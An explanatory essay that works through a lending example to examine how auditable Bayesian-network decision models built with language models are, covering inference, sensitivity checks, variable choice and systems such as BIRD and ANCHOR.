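# Are decision models built by language models auditable? Bayesian networks and the choices behind them

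## Bayesian networks and how a language model builds one

A Bayesian network is a probability model drawn as a diagram. It consists of variables, which represent the uncertain factors in a problem; arrows, which run from each variable to those that depend on it directly; and a table of probabilities for each variable. People use these networks to reason from symptoms to a disease, or from a late delivery to the supplier at fault. Building one is slow because someone has to draw the diagram and then find the numbers for the tables, either by questioning experts or by estimating them from data that many organisations do not have. *Human-AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* (Rahul and Chowdhury, 2026) reports that recent reviews identify the shortage of numbers as the main reason the method has spread slowly in operations research.

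In the last few years, researchers have used language models, AI systems trained to produce text, for parts of this work. A language model can propose plausible variables and links for almost any subject in seconds, but its probability estimates can be unreliable. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found in *BIRD* that GPT-4, a model from 2023, did worse than random guessing when its estimates were used to judge which of two circumstances better supported an outcome. Several designs therefore let the language model write all or part of the network and leave the calculation to ordinary probability software. Their designers say that this makes the decision auditable, because anyone can inspect the tables and repeat the calculations. But a language model still chose what to calculate, which leaves open whether the decision is auditable.

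(The products that companies now sell as "decision models" are something else: TypeSafe's Jev, which AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) dates to September 2026, and its competitors are fast, cheap classifiers that return a score, as Husain and Saha (2026) explain in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*.)

### A network for 700 borrowers

Suppose a lender has 700 borrowers who have fallen behind on their payments, some by a little and some by a lot. Each gets one of two repayment plans, X or Y, and the lender later counts how many have repaid.

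| | Repaid under plan X | Repaid under plan Y |
|---|---|---|
| Small arrears | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) |
| Large arrears | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) |

The lender is fictional, but the counts are real data from a well-known comparison of two treatments for kidney stones. Stone size is relabeled as arrears, treatment as plan, and success as repayment.

The three variables are arrears (small or large), plan (X or Y) and repayment (repaid or not repaid). In the first graph, an arrow runs from arrears to plan because the lender's staff looked at the debt before assigning a plan. Arrows also run from arrears to repayment, because a bigger debt is harder to clear, and from plan to repayment.

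```
        Arrears
        /     \
       v       v
    Plan ---> Repayment
```

A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it. Its probability table (called a conditional probability table, or CPT, in the literature) lists the probabilities of its states for each combination of its parents' states. Arrears have no parents, so their table has a single line, which shows that 51% of the borrowers (357 of 700) had small arrears. The table for plan has two lines, one for small arrears and one for large. Staff put 24% of the borrowers with small arrears on plan X (87 of 357) and 77% of those with large arrears (263 of 343). Repayment has two parents, so its table has four lines, which contain the four percentages above.

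Graph and tables together fix the probability of every possible combination of states, through a formula known as the factorisation:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

The probability of a full combination is the product of each variable's entry for the states its parents are in. For a borrower with small arrears who got plan X and repaid, that is 357/700 × 87/357 × 81/87 = 81/700, or 11.6%. This matches the share of such borrowers in the records, as it should.

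The chain rule of probability always allows a product like this when each factor conditions on all the variables earlier in the list. A Bayesian network conditions each variable only on its parents. (The arrows may not form a loop, so the variables can always be listed with parents before children.) Each missing arrow is therefore an assumption that, once a variable's parents are known, the earlier variable with no arrow to it makes no further difference. The repayment graph has no missing arrows, so it makes no such assumption. Its tables therefore need 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 numbers, as many as three two-state variables need without a graph.

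In larger networks, the graph greatly reduces the number of probabilities needed. Ten two-state variables need 1,023 without a graph, and at most 80 if no variable has more than three parents. The table for a single variable can still grow quickly as parents are added. A two-state variable with four parents of three states each needs 3⁴ = 81 probabilities. Rahul and Chowdhury use this case to show how much work is involved, but they print 27, which is the figure for three parents. Few experts could supply even 27 probabilities from intuition, so a language model is supposed to supply them instead.

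To use a network, a user enters evidence, the states observed in the case, and asks for a posterior, the probability of another variable's states given that evidence. Suppose a borrower did not repay and the size of the arrears is missing from the file. Without evidence, the probability of large arrears is 343/700, or 49%. Four combinations end in non-repayment. The two with large arrears have probabilities 71/700 (plan X) and 25/700 (plan Y), and the two with small arrears have 6/700 and 36/700. Large arrears account for 96/700 of the 138/700 total, so the posterior is 96/138, or 70%. The network can be used to infer arrears from repayment even though the arrow runs from arrears to repayment, because the factorisation gives the probability of every combination and any posterior can be calculated from sums of the relevant ones.

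To reach a decision, the lender can extend the Bayesian network into an influence diagram by adding decisions and values. A decision is something that a person or program sets, and a value is a score for how things turn out. In the lender's diagram, plan becomes a decision. The arrow from arrears to plan, which in the network represented how staff had assigned plans in the past, now means that the lender knows the arrears when choosing. If a repaid debt is worth 100 to the lender and an unpaid one nothing, a borrower with large arrears is worth 73.0 on average under plan X and 68.8 under plan Y, so the lender picks X. If plan X costs 5 more to run, its average worth falls to 68.0 and the lender should pick Y, even though the probabilities haven't changed.

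### Six steps, and who takes them

Someone who builds such a model from scratch goes through six steps.

1. Name the variables and their states. The lender could add income or earlier defaults, and has to draw the line between small and large arrears somewhere.
2. Draw the arrows.
3. Fill the tables, from all 700 records, from some of them, or from somebody's judgement.
4. Enter the case. A borrower's letter about a lost job and two missed instalments has to turn into states of variables.
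5. Compute the posterior.
6. Decide, by applying values or a cut-off to the posterior.

Only the fifth leaves no room for judgement once the others are settled. Designs differ in how many of the others they give to the language model.

The per-case network gives the language model the most freedom, since the model writes a new network for each decision. *A Hybrid Architecture for Options Wheel Strategy Decisions* (Kuang and Lin, 2025) uses this design for options trading. The language model names the variables, draws the arrows and picks the past trades, and a program then calculates the probabilities from counts of those trades. If the lender worked this way, two borrowers who applied on the same morning could get different graphs, and a checker would have two models to examine.

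When designers fix the form of every network in advance, the language model has less to decide and only fills in the content. In BIRD, a system by Feng and colleagues, the form is a set of factors that bear on a choice between two outcomes. The language model supplies the factors, their possible values and rough probabilities in words such as "likely", which a fitting procedure turns into numbers. For the lender, the language model might propose arrears, income and contact history as factors, but it could not draw an arrow from one factor to another.

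In the strictest design, people approve the whole network in advance, and the language model is used only to enter the details of each case. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) proposes such a design, called Glassbox, for benefit claims. The language model reads an applicant's file and suggests, for instance, that the employment variable be set to "unemployed". It cannot add a variable or change a table.

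| Step | Per-case network | Fixed form of network | Network that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the variables | Language model | Language model | People |
| Draw the arrows | Language model | Designers, once for all cases | People |
| Fill the tables | Language model picks records, program counts | Language model gives rough probabilities, program fits | People |
| Enter the case | Language model | Language model | Language model |
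| Compute | Program | Program | Program |
| Decide | Program, by a set rule | Program picks the likelier outcome | Institution, subject to appeal |

People and a language model can also share the work. In Rahul and Chowdhury's method, people draw the graph and define the states, and the language model then fills in the tables by answering a survey as a panel of simulated respondents. Their worked example, on whether customers will consult a practitioner of alternative medicine, has 8 variables and needs 99 independent numbers. If users find a line of a table implausible, they can overwrite it by hand.

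The two most important rows of the table are computing and entering the case. In all three designs, a program does the computing, which is the main basis for the promise of auditability, and the language model enters the case. So even a network that people drew up carefully calculates from evidence that a language model read out of a text. If the model mistakes large arrears for small ones, the calculated chance that a borrower on plan X will repay rises from 73% to 93%, even though the arithmetic is correct.

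### What "auditable" has to mean

The word "auditable" covers at least four abilities of an outside checker, someone who did not build the system, such as a regulator or an adviser acting for the borrower. The checker can see a part of the model, recompute it, trace it to its source, and test it against evidence. A part may pass some of these checks and fail others, so each check needs a separate verdict.

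A checker can see the 73% repayment rate for borrowers with large arrears on plan X if the table is open, and can recompute it by dividing 192 by 263. To trace it, the checker needs the 263 records and the name of whoever decided that these were the right records and that a debt of a certain size counts as large. To test it, the checker compares it with the repayment rate among similar borrowers whose records were not used to calculate it. If only 55 of the next 100 such borrowers repay, the result is about four standard errors below 73%, and the lender should stop relying on that entry, even if it is well documented.

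If a language model writes "73%" into the table from its general knowledge, the checker can still see the entry and recompute everything that follows from it. But the checker can trace the entry only to a prompt and an output, not to any records. The test on new borrowers is still available and just as strict. If the language model instead picks the 263 records out of many thousands, the checker can trace the percentage to real borrowers and easily repeat the division, but would most like to know why the model picked these borrowers over the others.

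Arrows are harder to check than numbers. Anyone can see an arrow, but to recompute it, a checker would have to give the same language model the same instructions and see whether it produces the arrow again. If it did, that would show that the model is consistent, but the arrow could still be wrong.

Kuang and Lin claim something close to all four abilities. They write that "every recommendation is auditable", and elsewhere that each component is visible, that all probabilities can be traced to historical data, that identical conditions always give the same decision and that users can verify predictions against data. These are strong claims for a design in which the language model performs most of the steps, and each of the four needs a different kind of support.

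There are two opposed views of what makes a decision model auditable. The first is that inspectable inference is enough. When software computes a decision from a written graph and written tables, a critic can point to the exact entry that is wrong, which nobody can do with a language model's bare answer. On this view, the origin of the graph and tables matters little, because anyone can read and dispute them.

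The other position is that the opacity moves from the language model's answer to its choice of variables, arrows and records. On this view, the reasons for those choices are still hidden, and the tidy calculation that follows makes people less likely to ask for them.

Leonelli gives arguments for both positions. People fix the structure before any calculation starts, so an applicant can contest a particular variable or dependency, which Leonelli thinks is impossible with explanations that a second program constructs afterwards. But Leonelli also warns that a badly specified graph gives results that are "internally coherent but normatively wrong", and that their orderly appearance may give them more authority than a language model's plain answer would have had. This warning is about graphs that people drew and an institution approved, and it applies more strongly to a graph that nobody looked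 at before the decision. The impact statement in *ANCHOR* (2026), which describes a newer system similar to BIRD, contains both positions. It credits the system with "a traceable audit trail" and then recommends "routine audits of mapped factors and inferred structures", which implies that the trail alone is not enough.

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) makes a broader case for separating language from calculation. It predicts that a system becomes more reliable and easier to audit when the language model stays at the interface and an explicit model of the problem makes the decision. Its one deployed test is a system that works on authentication events, where the decision took under 100 milliseconds and the language model's written account took up 60% of a typical response time of 6.3 seconds. The paper concedes that even this system's decisions can't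 be fully traced back to the original events, because the path runs through a learned encoder, a component produced by training rather than written by hand. The prediction also covers only language models that stay at the interface, whereas in a per-case network the language model writes the explicit model itself.

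## What a checker can verify in the inference

In all three designs a program computes the posterior, and a checker can verify that step completely. The checker needs only pencil and paper for a network as small as the lender's.

Take a borrower who was on plan Y and did not repay, and whose file no longer shows the size of the arrears. The lender wants to know how likely it is that they were large. Two combinations of states fit this evidence, and the factorisation gives the probability of each:

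- large arrears, plan Y, not repaid: 343/700 × 80/343 × 25/80 = 25/700
- small arrears, plan Y, not repaid: 357/700 × 270/357 × 36/270 = 36/700

The total is 61/700, so the posterior for large arrears is 25/61, or about 0.41. This matches the share in the records, where 25 of the 61 borrowers who failed to repay under plan Y had large arrears. The two methods agree because the repayment graph has no missing arrows. In a graph with missing arrows, a correctly calculated posterior can differ from the share in the records because it also depends on the assumptions behind those missing arrows.

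### Variable elimination

A program can't list every combination in a large network, since thirty two-state variables already have more than a billion. Exact software usually relies on variable elimination or a close relative of it, which reaches the same posterior through smaller sums. For the borrower above, it works like this:

1. Treat each probability table as a separate block of numbers, known as a factor.
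2. Enter the evidence by deleting every number that contradicts it. Only the entries for plan Y and non-repayment remain.
3. Eliminate each variable that is neither evidence nor the subject of the question. To do so, multiply the factors that contain it and add up the results over its states. In this case there is no such variable.
4. Multiply the remaining factors, separately for small and large arrears.
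5. Divide both products by their sum, so that they add up to one.

| | Small arrears | Large arrears |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all borrowers | 0.510 | 0.490 |
| Probability of plan Y | 0.756 | 0.233 |
| Probability of non-repayment under plan Y | 0.133 | 0.3125 |
| Product | 0.0514 | 0.0357 |
| Product divided by the sum (0.0871) | 0.59 | 0.41 |

Step 3 matters if the plan is also missing from the file. The program then multiplies the factors for plan and repayment and sums the products over the two plans, which removes the plan from the calculation. The sum is 87/357 × 6/87 + 270/357 × 36/270 = 42/357 for small arrears and 96/343 for large arrears. Multiplying these by the shares of small and large arrears gives 42/700 and 96/700, so the posterior probability of large arrears is 96/(42 + 96), or 70%. Listing all four combinations gave the same figure.

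This saves nothing with three variables. But in a chain of thirty variables with two states each, where each variable points only to the next, the program can eliminate them one by one and never needs a table with more than four entries.

The saving depends on the graph. When variables are densely connected, the intermediate tables can grow too large, and programs use approximations instead. A checker then can't expect two programs to agree to the last decimal, and has to be careful with small probabilities. In *An exploratory study of hybrid explanation of Bayesian network derived likelihood ratios* (2026), Keppens applies a common approximation, loopy belief propagation, to a four-variable network about a violent crime. The approximate probability that traces passed from suspect to victim is 0.0039, and the exact one is 0.0101. Keppens counts this as an error of less than 0.01, which is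 fair for explaining the model. But the approximate figure is too low by a factor of 2.6, which would matter if a decision depended on it.

### Mechanical checks

A checker can find several kinds of fault without knowing anything about lending. To test for loops, a program repeatedly removes a variable that has no parents, along with its arrows. If variables remain and every one has a parent, the arrows form a loop and the file doesn't describe a Bayesian network. Each table must have all its lines, and the entries in each line must lie between zero and one and add up to one. Repayment needs four lines, so a table with three is missing one kind of borrower.

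Where a table cites records, the checking program can recount them. Some entries look suspicious even without the records. An entry of 0.70 that cites seven borrowers can't be a simple proportion, because 4/7 is 0.57 and 5/7 is 0.71. The entry may still be legitimate, since many programs add a small amount to every count to avoid entries of exactly zero. If five borrowers had the outcome and two did not, adding 0.25 to each count gives 5.25 out of 7.5, which is exactly 0.70. The documentation has to state the amount added, or nobody can recompute the table.

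The last mechanical check is to load the same graph, tables and evidence into a second program and compare the posteriors. The second program should be independent of the first, because two programs built on the same software library may share its errors.

A checker can also ask more specific questions about a network. *BayesL* (2025) provides a formal language for asking, for example, whether a posterior passes a threshold after a change to one table entry. One of its examples is about a student's grade and letter of recommendation. The question in words is whether a strong letter becomes more than 70% likely once the chance of a high grade, for an intelligent student on a difficult course, goes up to 0.9. The formula, however, is for the probability of a strong letter given a high grade. In the textbook version of this network, the letter depends only on the grade, so the change can't affect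 that probability. Software would evaluate the formula correctly without answering the question in words.

Designers can build checks into the process that writes the model. *LAMDA*, a workflow described in the journal *Decision Analysis*, uses language models to turn plain-language descriptions into influence diagrams and fixes faults through verification and regeneration. This should spare people a lot of routine correction. But a diagram that passed on the fifth attempt would look just like one that passed on the first, so a checker should also ask for the rejected versions.

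### How far one table entry can move the result

Even when the arithmetic is correct, a checker will want to know how much the result depends on any one number. Sensitivity analysis answers this by treating a table entry as an unknown. Let t be the probability that a borrower with large arrears fails to repay under plan Y, which the records put at 25/80, or 0.3125. If everything else stays the same, the posterior for large arrears after non-repayment under plan Y is

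80t / (80t + 36)

At t = 0.3125 this is 0.41, and at t = 0.5 it is 0.53. The posterior has the form (at + b)/(ct + d) when t is any single entry of any Bayesian network, because each product in the factorisation uses only one entry from each table and so contains t at most once. The probability of the evidence is therefore a straight-line function of t, and so is the probability of the evidence together with the state. The posterior is the second divided by the first. When t changes, the other entries in its line must also change so that the line still adds up to one. With two states, the other entry is 1 − t. A checker who can run the program but not look inside it can usually work out the whole curve from three runs with different values of t.

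Suppose the lender sends an adviser to any borrower whose arrears are more likely large than small. Under the formula, the decision changes at t = 0.45. That is about 2.7 standard errors above the 0.3125 in the records, so chance variation among 80 borrowers is unlikely to account for the gap. If a language model had supplied the 0.3125 from its general knowledge, there would be no standard error, and the checker would have to judge whether an error of 14 percentage points is plausible. Even if every borrower with large arrears failed under plan Y, the posterior would be only 80/116, or 0.69.

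A checker who varies one entry at a time can miss errors that add up. If t rises to 0.40, the posterior is 0.47. If instead the failure rate for small arrears under plan Y falls from 0.133 to 0.10, the posterior is 0.48. Neither change alone is enough to send the adviser, but together they give a posterior of 0.54, which is enough.

In *The Sensitivity of Belief Networks to Imprecise Probabilities* (1996), Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues tested how accurate table entries need to be. They added random errors to the entries of networks that diagnose liver and bile diseases. Even large errors made little difference to the average probability that the networks gave to the diseases actually present. In a follow-up the same year, Henrion and colleagues suggested that this was because errors in opposite directions partly cancel in an average over many cases, and because many of the posteriors were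 already close to zero or one, where errors hardly move them.

Later work has mostly supported this. Oniśko and Druzdzel (2013) rounded the entries of seven medical networks to increasingly coarse scales and found that diagnostic accuracy barely fell, as long as the rounding produced no zeros. No amount of evidence can outweigh an erroneous zero. If the table gives a probability of 0 that borrowers with large arrears fail under plan Y, then t is 0, and the posterior for large arrears stays at 0 whatever else the lender learns about this borrower.

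The effect of a wrong table entry also has a mathematical limit. *When Do Numbers Really Matter?* (Chan and Darwiche, 2002) proves that changing one entry of a two-state variable can't multiply the odds of a posterior by more than it multiplies the odds of the entry. For example, raising t from 0.3125 to 0.5 multiplies its odds by 2.2 and the odds of large arrears by 1.6. A conclusion based on a posterior of 0.99 can therefore hold even if the tables are quite rough, but one based on 0.48 may not.

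These results are only partly reassuring for the lender's borrowers. The early experiments measured averages over many patients, whereas someone who contests a decision cares about one posterior, which may be close to the cut-off. The experiments also used random errors, but if a language model consistently overrates the risk of one group, its errors won't cancel out.

### Tracing the evidence and putting it into words

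A borrower may want to know which facts led to the result. The simplest way to find out is to remove a piece of evidence and compute the posterior again.

| Evidence entered | Probability of large arrears |
|---|---|
| None | 0.49 |
| Plan Y | 0.23 |
| Not repaid | 0.70 |
| Plan Y and not repaid | 0.41 |

Plan Y lowers the probability because staff put few large debts on that plan. Non-repayment raises the probability by 21 percentage points if the lender enters it before the plan and by 18 if the lender enters it after, so an explanation that gives either figure has to state the order.

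Forensic scientists often measure the weight of evidence by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Under plan Y, non-repayment is 2.34 times as probable with large arrears as with small ones (0.3125 against 0.133). Before this evidence, the odds of large arrears are 80 to 270. Multiplying them by 2.34 gives odds of 25 to 36, which is again a probability of 0.41.

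The weight of a piece of evidence can depend heavily on what investigators already know. In a network that Keppens uses, a match between the suspect and a trace found on the victim has, by itself, a likelihood ratio of about 390 in favour of guilt. If investigators have already found a trace of the victim on the suspect, the ratio drops to about 18, because the earlier find makes contact between the two likely even if the suspect is innocent. One older family of explanation methods tracked only whether evidence raised or lowered a probability, so it could not show this difference.

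Few loan applicants or jurors will read tables of likelihood ratios, so someone has to put the result into words. Leonelli's Glassbox design, in which people approve the whole network, gives this last step to a language model. The applicant would then read a text that the network did not produce, so a checker has to compare that text with the network's result.

Keppens tested how well GPT-5.4, a leading model at the time, could do this with four forensic networks of 4 to 14 variables. In one condition, the model received the complete network and had to calculate the likelihood ratio itself, 100 times for each network. On two networks, the answers were right apart from rounding. On the network with the two traces, nearly half the answers were about 390 instead of 18 because the model had ignored the earlier find. A typical wrong answer included a note incorrectly explaining why the earlier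 find made no difference. On a network about a jury's verdict, 4 of the 100 answers were about 1.21 instead of 0.66, which turns evidence for innocence into evidence for guilt. Keppens could not establish why the model made this error.

When the prompt supplied the exact probabilities and the ratio, with an instruction not to recalculate them, all the ratios were right. The explanations also became shorter, and for the jury network they were about 390 words instead of 820.

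But a correct ratio doesn't guarantee a good explanation. In the jury network, a juror learns after a "not guilty" verdict that the defendant has earlier convictions. This counts in favour of innocence, because an innocent person with a record is more likely to be charged than one without. When the language model had only the exact probabilities, its first explanation repeated them without giving this reason, though it came closer after a user objected that the result was counterintuitive. When Keppens added information about how evidence flows through the network, the explanations often included the reason straight away.

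The study covers one language model and four small networks. Keppens repeated the calculations but did not measure how much the explanations vary from run to run, or whether readers understand them. The lesson for an audit is to let software supply every number in the text and to check each stated reason against the network by removing the evidence it cites.

### Graphs without tables

Some systems draw a graph but never write the probability tables. In *BayesAgent*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call their version verbalized probabilistic graphical modeling. The language model names a few hidden variables, such as whether a piece of retrieved text is relevant to the question, and draws arrows between them. It then describes each dependency in words. For a new question, it reads these descriptions and states the posteriors itself, as numbers in its reply.

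A program does carry out the final step. It collects several replies and, in the extended version of the method, combines them by the formula

(nₖ + λpₖ) / (n + λ)

Here n is the number of replies, nₖ the number that gave answer k, pₖ the probability that the language model stated for k, and λ a weight that the researchers tune on data. If two of three replies give the same answer, its stated probability is 0.8 and λ is 2, the result is (2 + 2 × 0.8)/(3 + 2), or 0.72. A checker can recompute the 0.72 but not the 0.8, because there are no tables to compute it from.

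The method nevertheless does well when tested on outcomes. Huang and colleagues compared it with a tool-using system that also stated its confidence, using 4,241 science questions. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 1.05 percentage points for the method, compared with 8.65 for the tool-using system, and its accuracy was slightly higher, at 86.4% compared with 85.2%. In another experiment, they shuffled the explanations attached to 603 questions about pictures. A hidden variable for whether explanation and picture matched detected 87% of the mismatches but also wrongly flagged about 22% of the unshuffled questions.

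A system can pass a test against evidence even when nobody can recompute its posteriors. Good average accuracy may be enough for an organisation answering thousands of similar questions. It is little help to a borrower who disputes a single answer, because a system that is right 86% of the time may still have been wrong about that borrower.

A small change in design lets a checker verify much of the inference. In the 20 Questions game in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a language model estimates, for each candidate, how likely "yes" and "no" would be if that candidate were the hidden entity. A fixed rule then drops every candidate for which the model gave an actual answer a probability of 0.2 or less. The estimates still come from a language model, but anyone with a log of them can repeat the filtering and see which estimate removed which candidate.

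### What the checks take as given

All the checks on the lender's network take its variables, graph and records as given. A network can pass every check even if it leaves out income, reverses the arrow between arrears and plan (with its tables refilled to match), or takes its tables from 80 badly chosen borrowers. Sensitivity analysis can't test the effect of leaving out income, because it only varies numbers already in the tables.

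Language models make mistakes of this kind. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) examined how they build models that predict risks for individual people when the recorded outcomes depend on earlier decisions. The lender's records are an example, because they show how each borrower did under the plan that staff chose, not how the same borrower would have done under the other plan. In the child-welfare and healthcare settings, no response from the initial set of models handled this correctly without guidance. When the prompt specified what to estimate, the assumption to make and the procedure to use, 99–100% of responses followed these instructions correctly. These rates exclude responses that produced no method for individual predictions, such as refusals. When the guidance was only partial, a further set of frontier models did substantially better than the initial set.

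The language models could implement a correct specification almost every time when given one, but often failed to produce one themselves. Some responses mentioned the problem in their explanations and then ignored it in the code. Rerunning that code on the same data would produce the same wrong result.

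## Choosing the variables and reading a case into them

People can use a network to answer questions only about the variables in it. Before drawing any arrows, someone has to decide which factors to include, what each one means and where one state ends and the next begins. In a per-case network, the language model makes all these decisions and also reads the borrower's letter.

Choices made before the calculation can greatly affect the result. *CausalVerify* (2026) tested nine language models on complete analyses of cause and effect. When the models designed the study themselves, they fully recovered the reference results in 15.0% of eligible runs. When the researchers supplied the correct design and its conventions, the figure rose to 51.5%. But a study design covers more than a list of variables, and almost half the runs still fell short of full recovery.

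### A missing variable leaves no trace

Suppose the lender's network has only two variables, plan and repayment. Of the 350 borrowers on plan X, 273 repaid (78.0%), and of the 350 on plan Y, 289 did (82.6%). Plan Y looks better by almost five percentage points. But in the network that includes arrears, plan X is better for both small and large debts.

The smaller network's posteriors do not reveal that arrears were left out. If a borrower did not repay, the probability that they were on plan X is 77/138, or 56%, in both networks. The networks agree on every posterior that involves only plan and repayment, because summing over arrears in the larger network produces the smaller one's tables. As long as staff keep assigning plans as before, a checker could recompute every posterior and test every table entry on new borrowers without learning that arrears mattered.

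The larger network has the same weakness if it leaves out income. Its table gives borrowers with large arrears a 73% chance of repaying under plan X. That entry would be correct if each of them had a 73% chance, but also if half had steady incomes and a 96% chance and the other half had irregular incomes and a 50% chance.

A carefully chosen set of variables can make a false graph look like the only possible one. *Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026) analyses how someone could mislead an audience this way without falsifying any data. In its example, an MBA has no effect on earnings, but ability and social skills affect both who takes an MBA and who earns more. A business school shows people only three variables: education, earnings and work experience. Education and experience are unrelated overall but related among people with similar earnings. In the only graph of these three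 variables that fits this pattern, education and experience both affect earnings.

An employer who wants to correct this has to disclose every common cause of education and earnings before the false arrow disappears. Disclosing ability is not enough, because social skills still connect the two. Leaving out variables can't, however, persuade a careful audience that an effect runs in the opposite direction to the true one. A language model's list of variables restricts what the data can reveal in the same way, even if nobody intends to mislead.

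Language models may also be better at finding some missing variables than others. In *Hypothesizing Missing Causal Variables with LLMs*, Sheth, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2024) gave models incomplete graphs and asked them to name the missing variables. The models of the time were good at naming variables that lie between a cause and its effect, but worse at naming causes and effects. If this holds for lending, a model would suggest the size of the monthly instalment, through which a plan affects repayment, more readily than income, which may have influenced both the plan and the repayment.

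### Definitions and cut-points

A variable called "arrears" needs a definition that states which debts count and when the lender measured them. Arrears on the day before the offer may influence which plan staff choose, while arrears three months later may result from the plan, for instance because high first instalments left some borrowers further behind. The two variables could have the same name, the same two states and even the same counts, but they need different arrows and can lead to different decisions. "Repaid" also needs a definition that states whether it means paying in full or catching up, and by what date.

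Where the line between two states is drawn also affects the predictions. Suppose the lender counts debts above £1,000 as large and then lowers the line to £800. Twenty borrowers on plan Y owe an amount in between, and 15 of them (75%) repaid. Moving them from the small group to the large one raises the repayment rate for small arrears from 86.7% to 87.6% (219 of 250) and the rate for large arrears from 68.8% to 70.0% (70 of 100). Both rates rise, although no borrower's repayment changed, because the twenty repaid at a lower rate than the rest of the small group and a higher rate than the original large group. The predicted chance of repayment for a borrower who owes £900 falls from 87% to 70%.

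Neither cutoff is wrong, but in per-case networks the cutoff can differ between borrowers, so two borrowers with the same debt may get different predictions.

### How BIRD finds factors and reads a case

BIRD, which Feng and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, shows these choices in detail. If the lender used it to judge whether a borrower will repay, it would work like this:

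1. The language model receives the general question without the details of the case, so that these can't influence its choice of factors. For each outcome, it writes ten sentences describing circumstances that would make the outcome more likely.
2. It condenses the sentences into factors with possible values, such as steady or irregular income.
3. It judges which outcome each value supports. The program drops factors that make no difference. A value starts with a probability of 75% for an outcome it supports, 25% for one it counts against and 50% if it is neutral.
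4. The program draws 128 random combinations in which every factor has a value. The language model rates each on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", which the program converts into percentages (0, 20, 40, 50, 60, 80 and 100). It then adjusts the probabilities from step 3 until they reproduce these ratings as closely as possible.
5. The language model reads the case and picks the value of each factor that the text implies, if there is one. It does this three times, the majority counts, and the model then reviews the selection once more.
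6. The program combines the probabilities.

Feng and colleagues call the construction of the model abduction, and the reading and calculation deduction. The calculation uses the formula

P(outcome | values) = ∏pⱼ / (∏pⱼ + ∏(1 − pⱼ))

where pⱼ is the probability of the outcome given the value of factor j alone. Suppose the fitted probability of repayment is 0.7 for small arrears, 0.4 for irregular income, 0.6 for borrowers who answer letters and 0.3 for those who don't. The file mentions small arrears and an irregular income but says nothing about letters. The program works out both possibilities:

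- answers letters: 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.168 for repayment and 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.072 against, which gives 0.70
- does not answer letters: 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.084 for repayment and 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.126 against, which gives 0.40

BIRD gives unmentioned values equal weight, so the result is 0.55. It can also generate a question about the most important missing factor, which here might be whether the borrower answers letters. In 250 comparisons, annotators preferred BIRD's question 52.8% of the time and one the language model wrote directly 32.8% of the time.

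A checker can repeat the whole calculation and see where the designers made assumptions. If 90% of borrowers answer letters, the result should be 0.67 instead of 0.55. The formula starts from even odds, although 80% of the lender's borrowers repaid. It also treats the factors as separate pieces of evidence. If the language model listed small arrears under three different names, each with a probability of 0.7, this single fact would raise the probability of repayment to 0.93. The fitting in step 4 may offset some of this double counting. BIRD's factors do overlap in an example from *ANCHOR*, where three of the factors for a question about boiling noodles are about cooking time.

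Feng and colleagues tested BIRD on 350 pairs of circumstances. Both circumstances in a pair supported the same outcome, and people had judged which supported it more strongly or whether they were equal. BIRD had to estimate a probability for each circumstance separately. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false answers, was 0.59. GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning scored 0.29, below the 0.33 expected from random guessing. GPT-4 scored 0.54 when it saw both circumstances together and only had to choose.

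The test shows that BIRD ranks circumstances fairly well, but not that a probability of 0.55 from BIRD is accurate. Feng and colleagues chose comparisons partly because the seven annotators in a pilot study could not agree on absolute probabilities. A lender that applies a cut-off needs the absolute probability to be accurate.

BIRD's advantage was smaller when the task was to pick the more likely outcome. With the language model Llama 3.1, it beat step-by-step reasoning by 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points on three data sets. With the older Llama 2, it did better on one and worse on the other two. These figures leave out the cases that BIRD labelled "unknown" because the text matched none of its factors. They made up 19–34% of each data set with Llama 3.1 and 31–54% with Llama 2.

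Using Llama 2, Feng and colleagues also examined cases in which BIRD was wrong and the language model's direct answer was right. In 56.7% of them, the factors did not cover everything relevant in the text. In another 30%, the model had picked a value that the text did not imply. The remaining 13.3% came from an inaccurate final probability. So almost nine in ten of these errors arose from the choice of factors or the reading of the case, and recomputing the result would not reveal them.

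### Fewer unknown cases

ANCHOR, published in May 2026, tries to reduce the number of unknown cases by using many more factors. It aims for 40 or 80 per question, depending on the data set, and groups them by theme. A search then finds the themes and factors closest in meaning to the case, and the language model selects from these. To limit double counting, the language model also names hidden variables that link related factors. The program averages the results of the network with these hidden variables and a simpler model that treats the factors as independent.

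In a test with 530 pairs of circumstances and the same language model for both systems, *ANCHOR* covered 99.95% of cases and BIRD 87.77%. *ANCHOR*'s F1 score was 0.606 and BIRD's was 0.421. BIRD's score rose to 0.526 when the researchers forced it to match every case with at least one factor.

High coverage doesn't mean that the matches are right. When the researchers removed the grouping by theme, coverage was still 98.8%, but the F1 score fell from 0.596 to 0.400. In one of their examples, a cook is preparing a large quantity of noodles. BIRD found no matching factor, while ANCHOR found nine, including both "effective breakdown of starches" and "starch breakdown inefficiency". The prompts help explain the difference, since BIRD's requires strict matching and ANCHOR's includes the instruction "Be inclusive rather than restrictive". The researchers acknowledge in their impact statement that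 fewer unknowns can mean more matches that are confident but wrong, especially when inputs are unfamiliar or manipulated.

An answer of "unknown" helps an auditor because it shows that the model has a gap. But BIRD gives this answer only when nothing in the text matches a factor. Suppose a letter mentions two missed instalments and a partner's serious illness, and no factor covers illness. BIRD would calculate a probability from the arrears alone, and nothing in the result would show that it had left out the illness.

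To build an influence diagram, someone also has to list the options and decide what counts as a good outcome. *LAMDA* drafts and repairs these diagrams automatically. On a new set of typical decision problems, it led to better decisions than language models made alone or with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers also extended it to combine opinions from several sources, and applied it to discussions among disease-control experts about a hypothetical pandemic.

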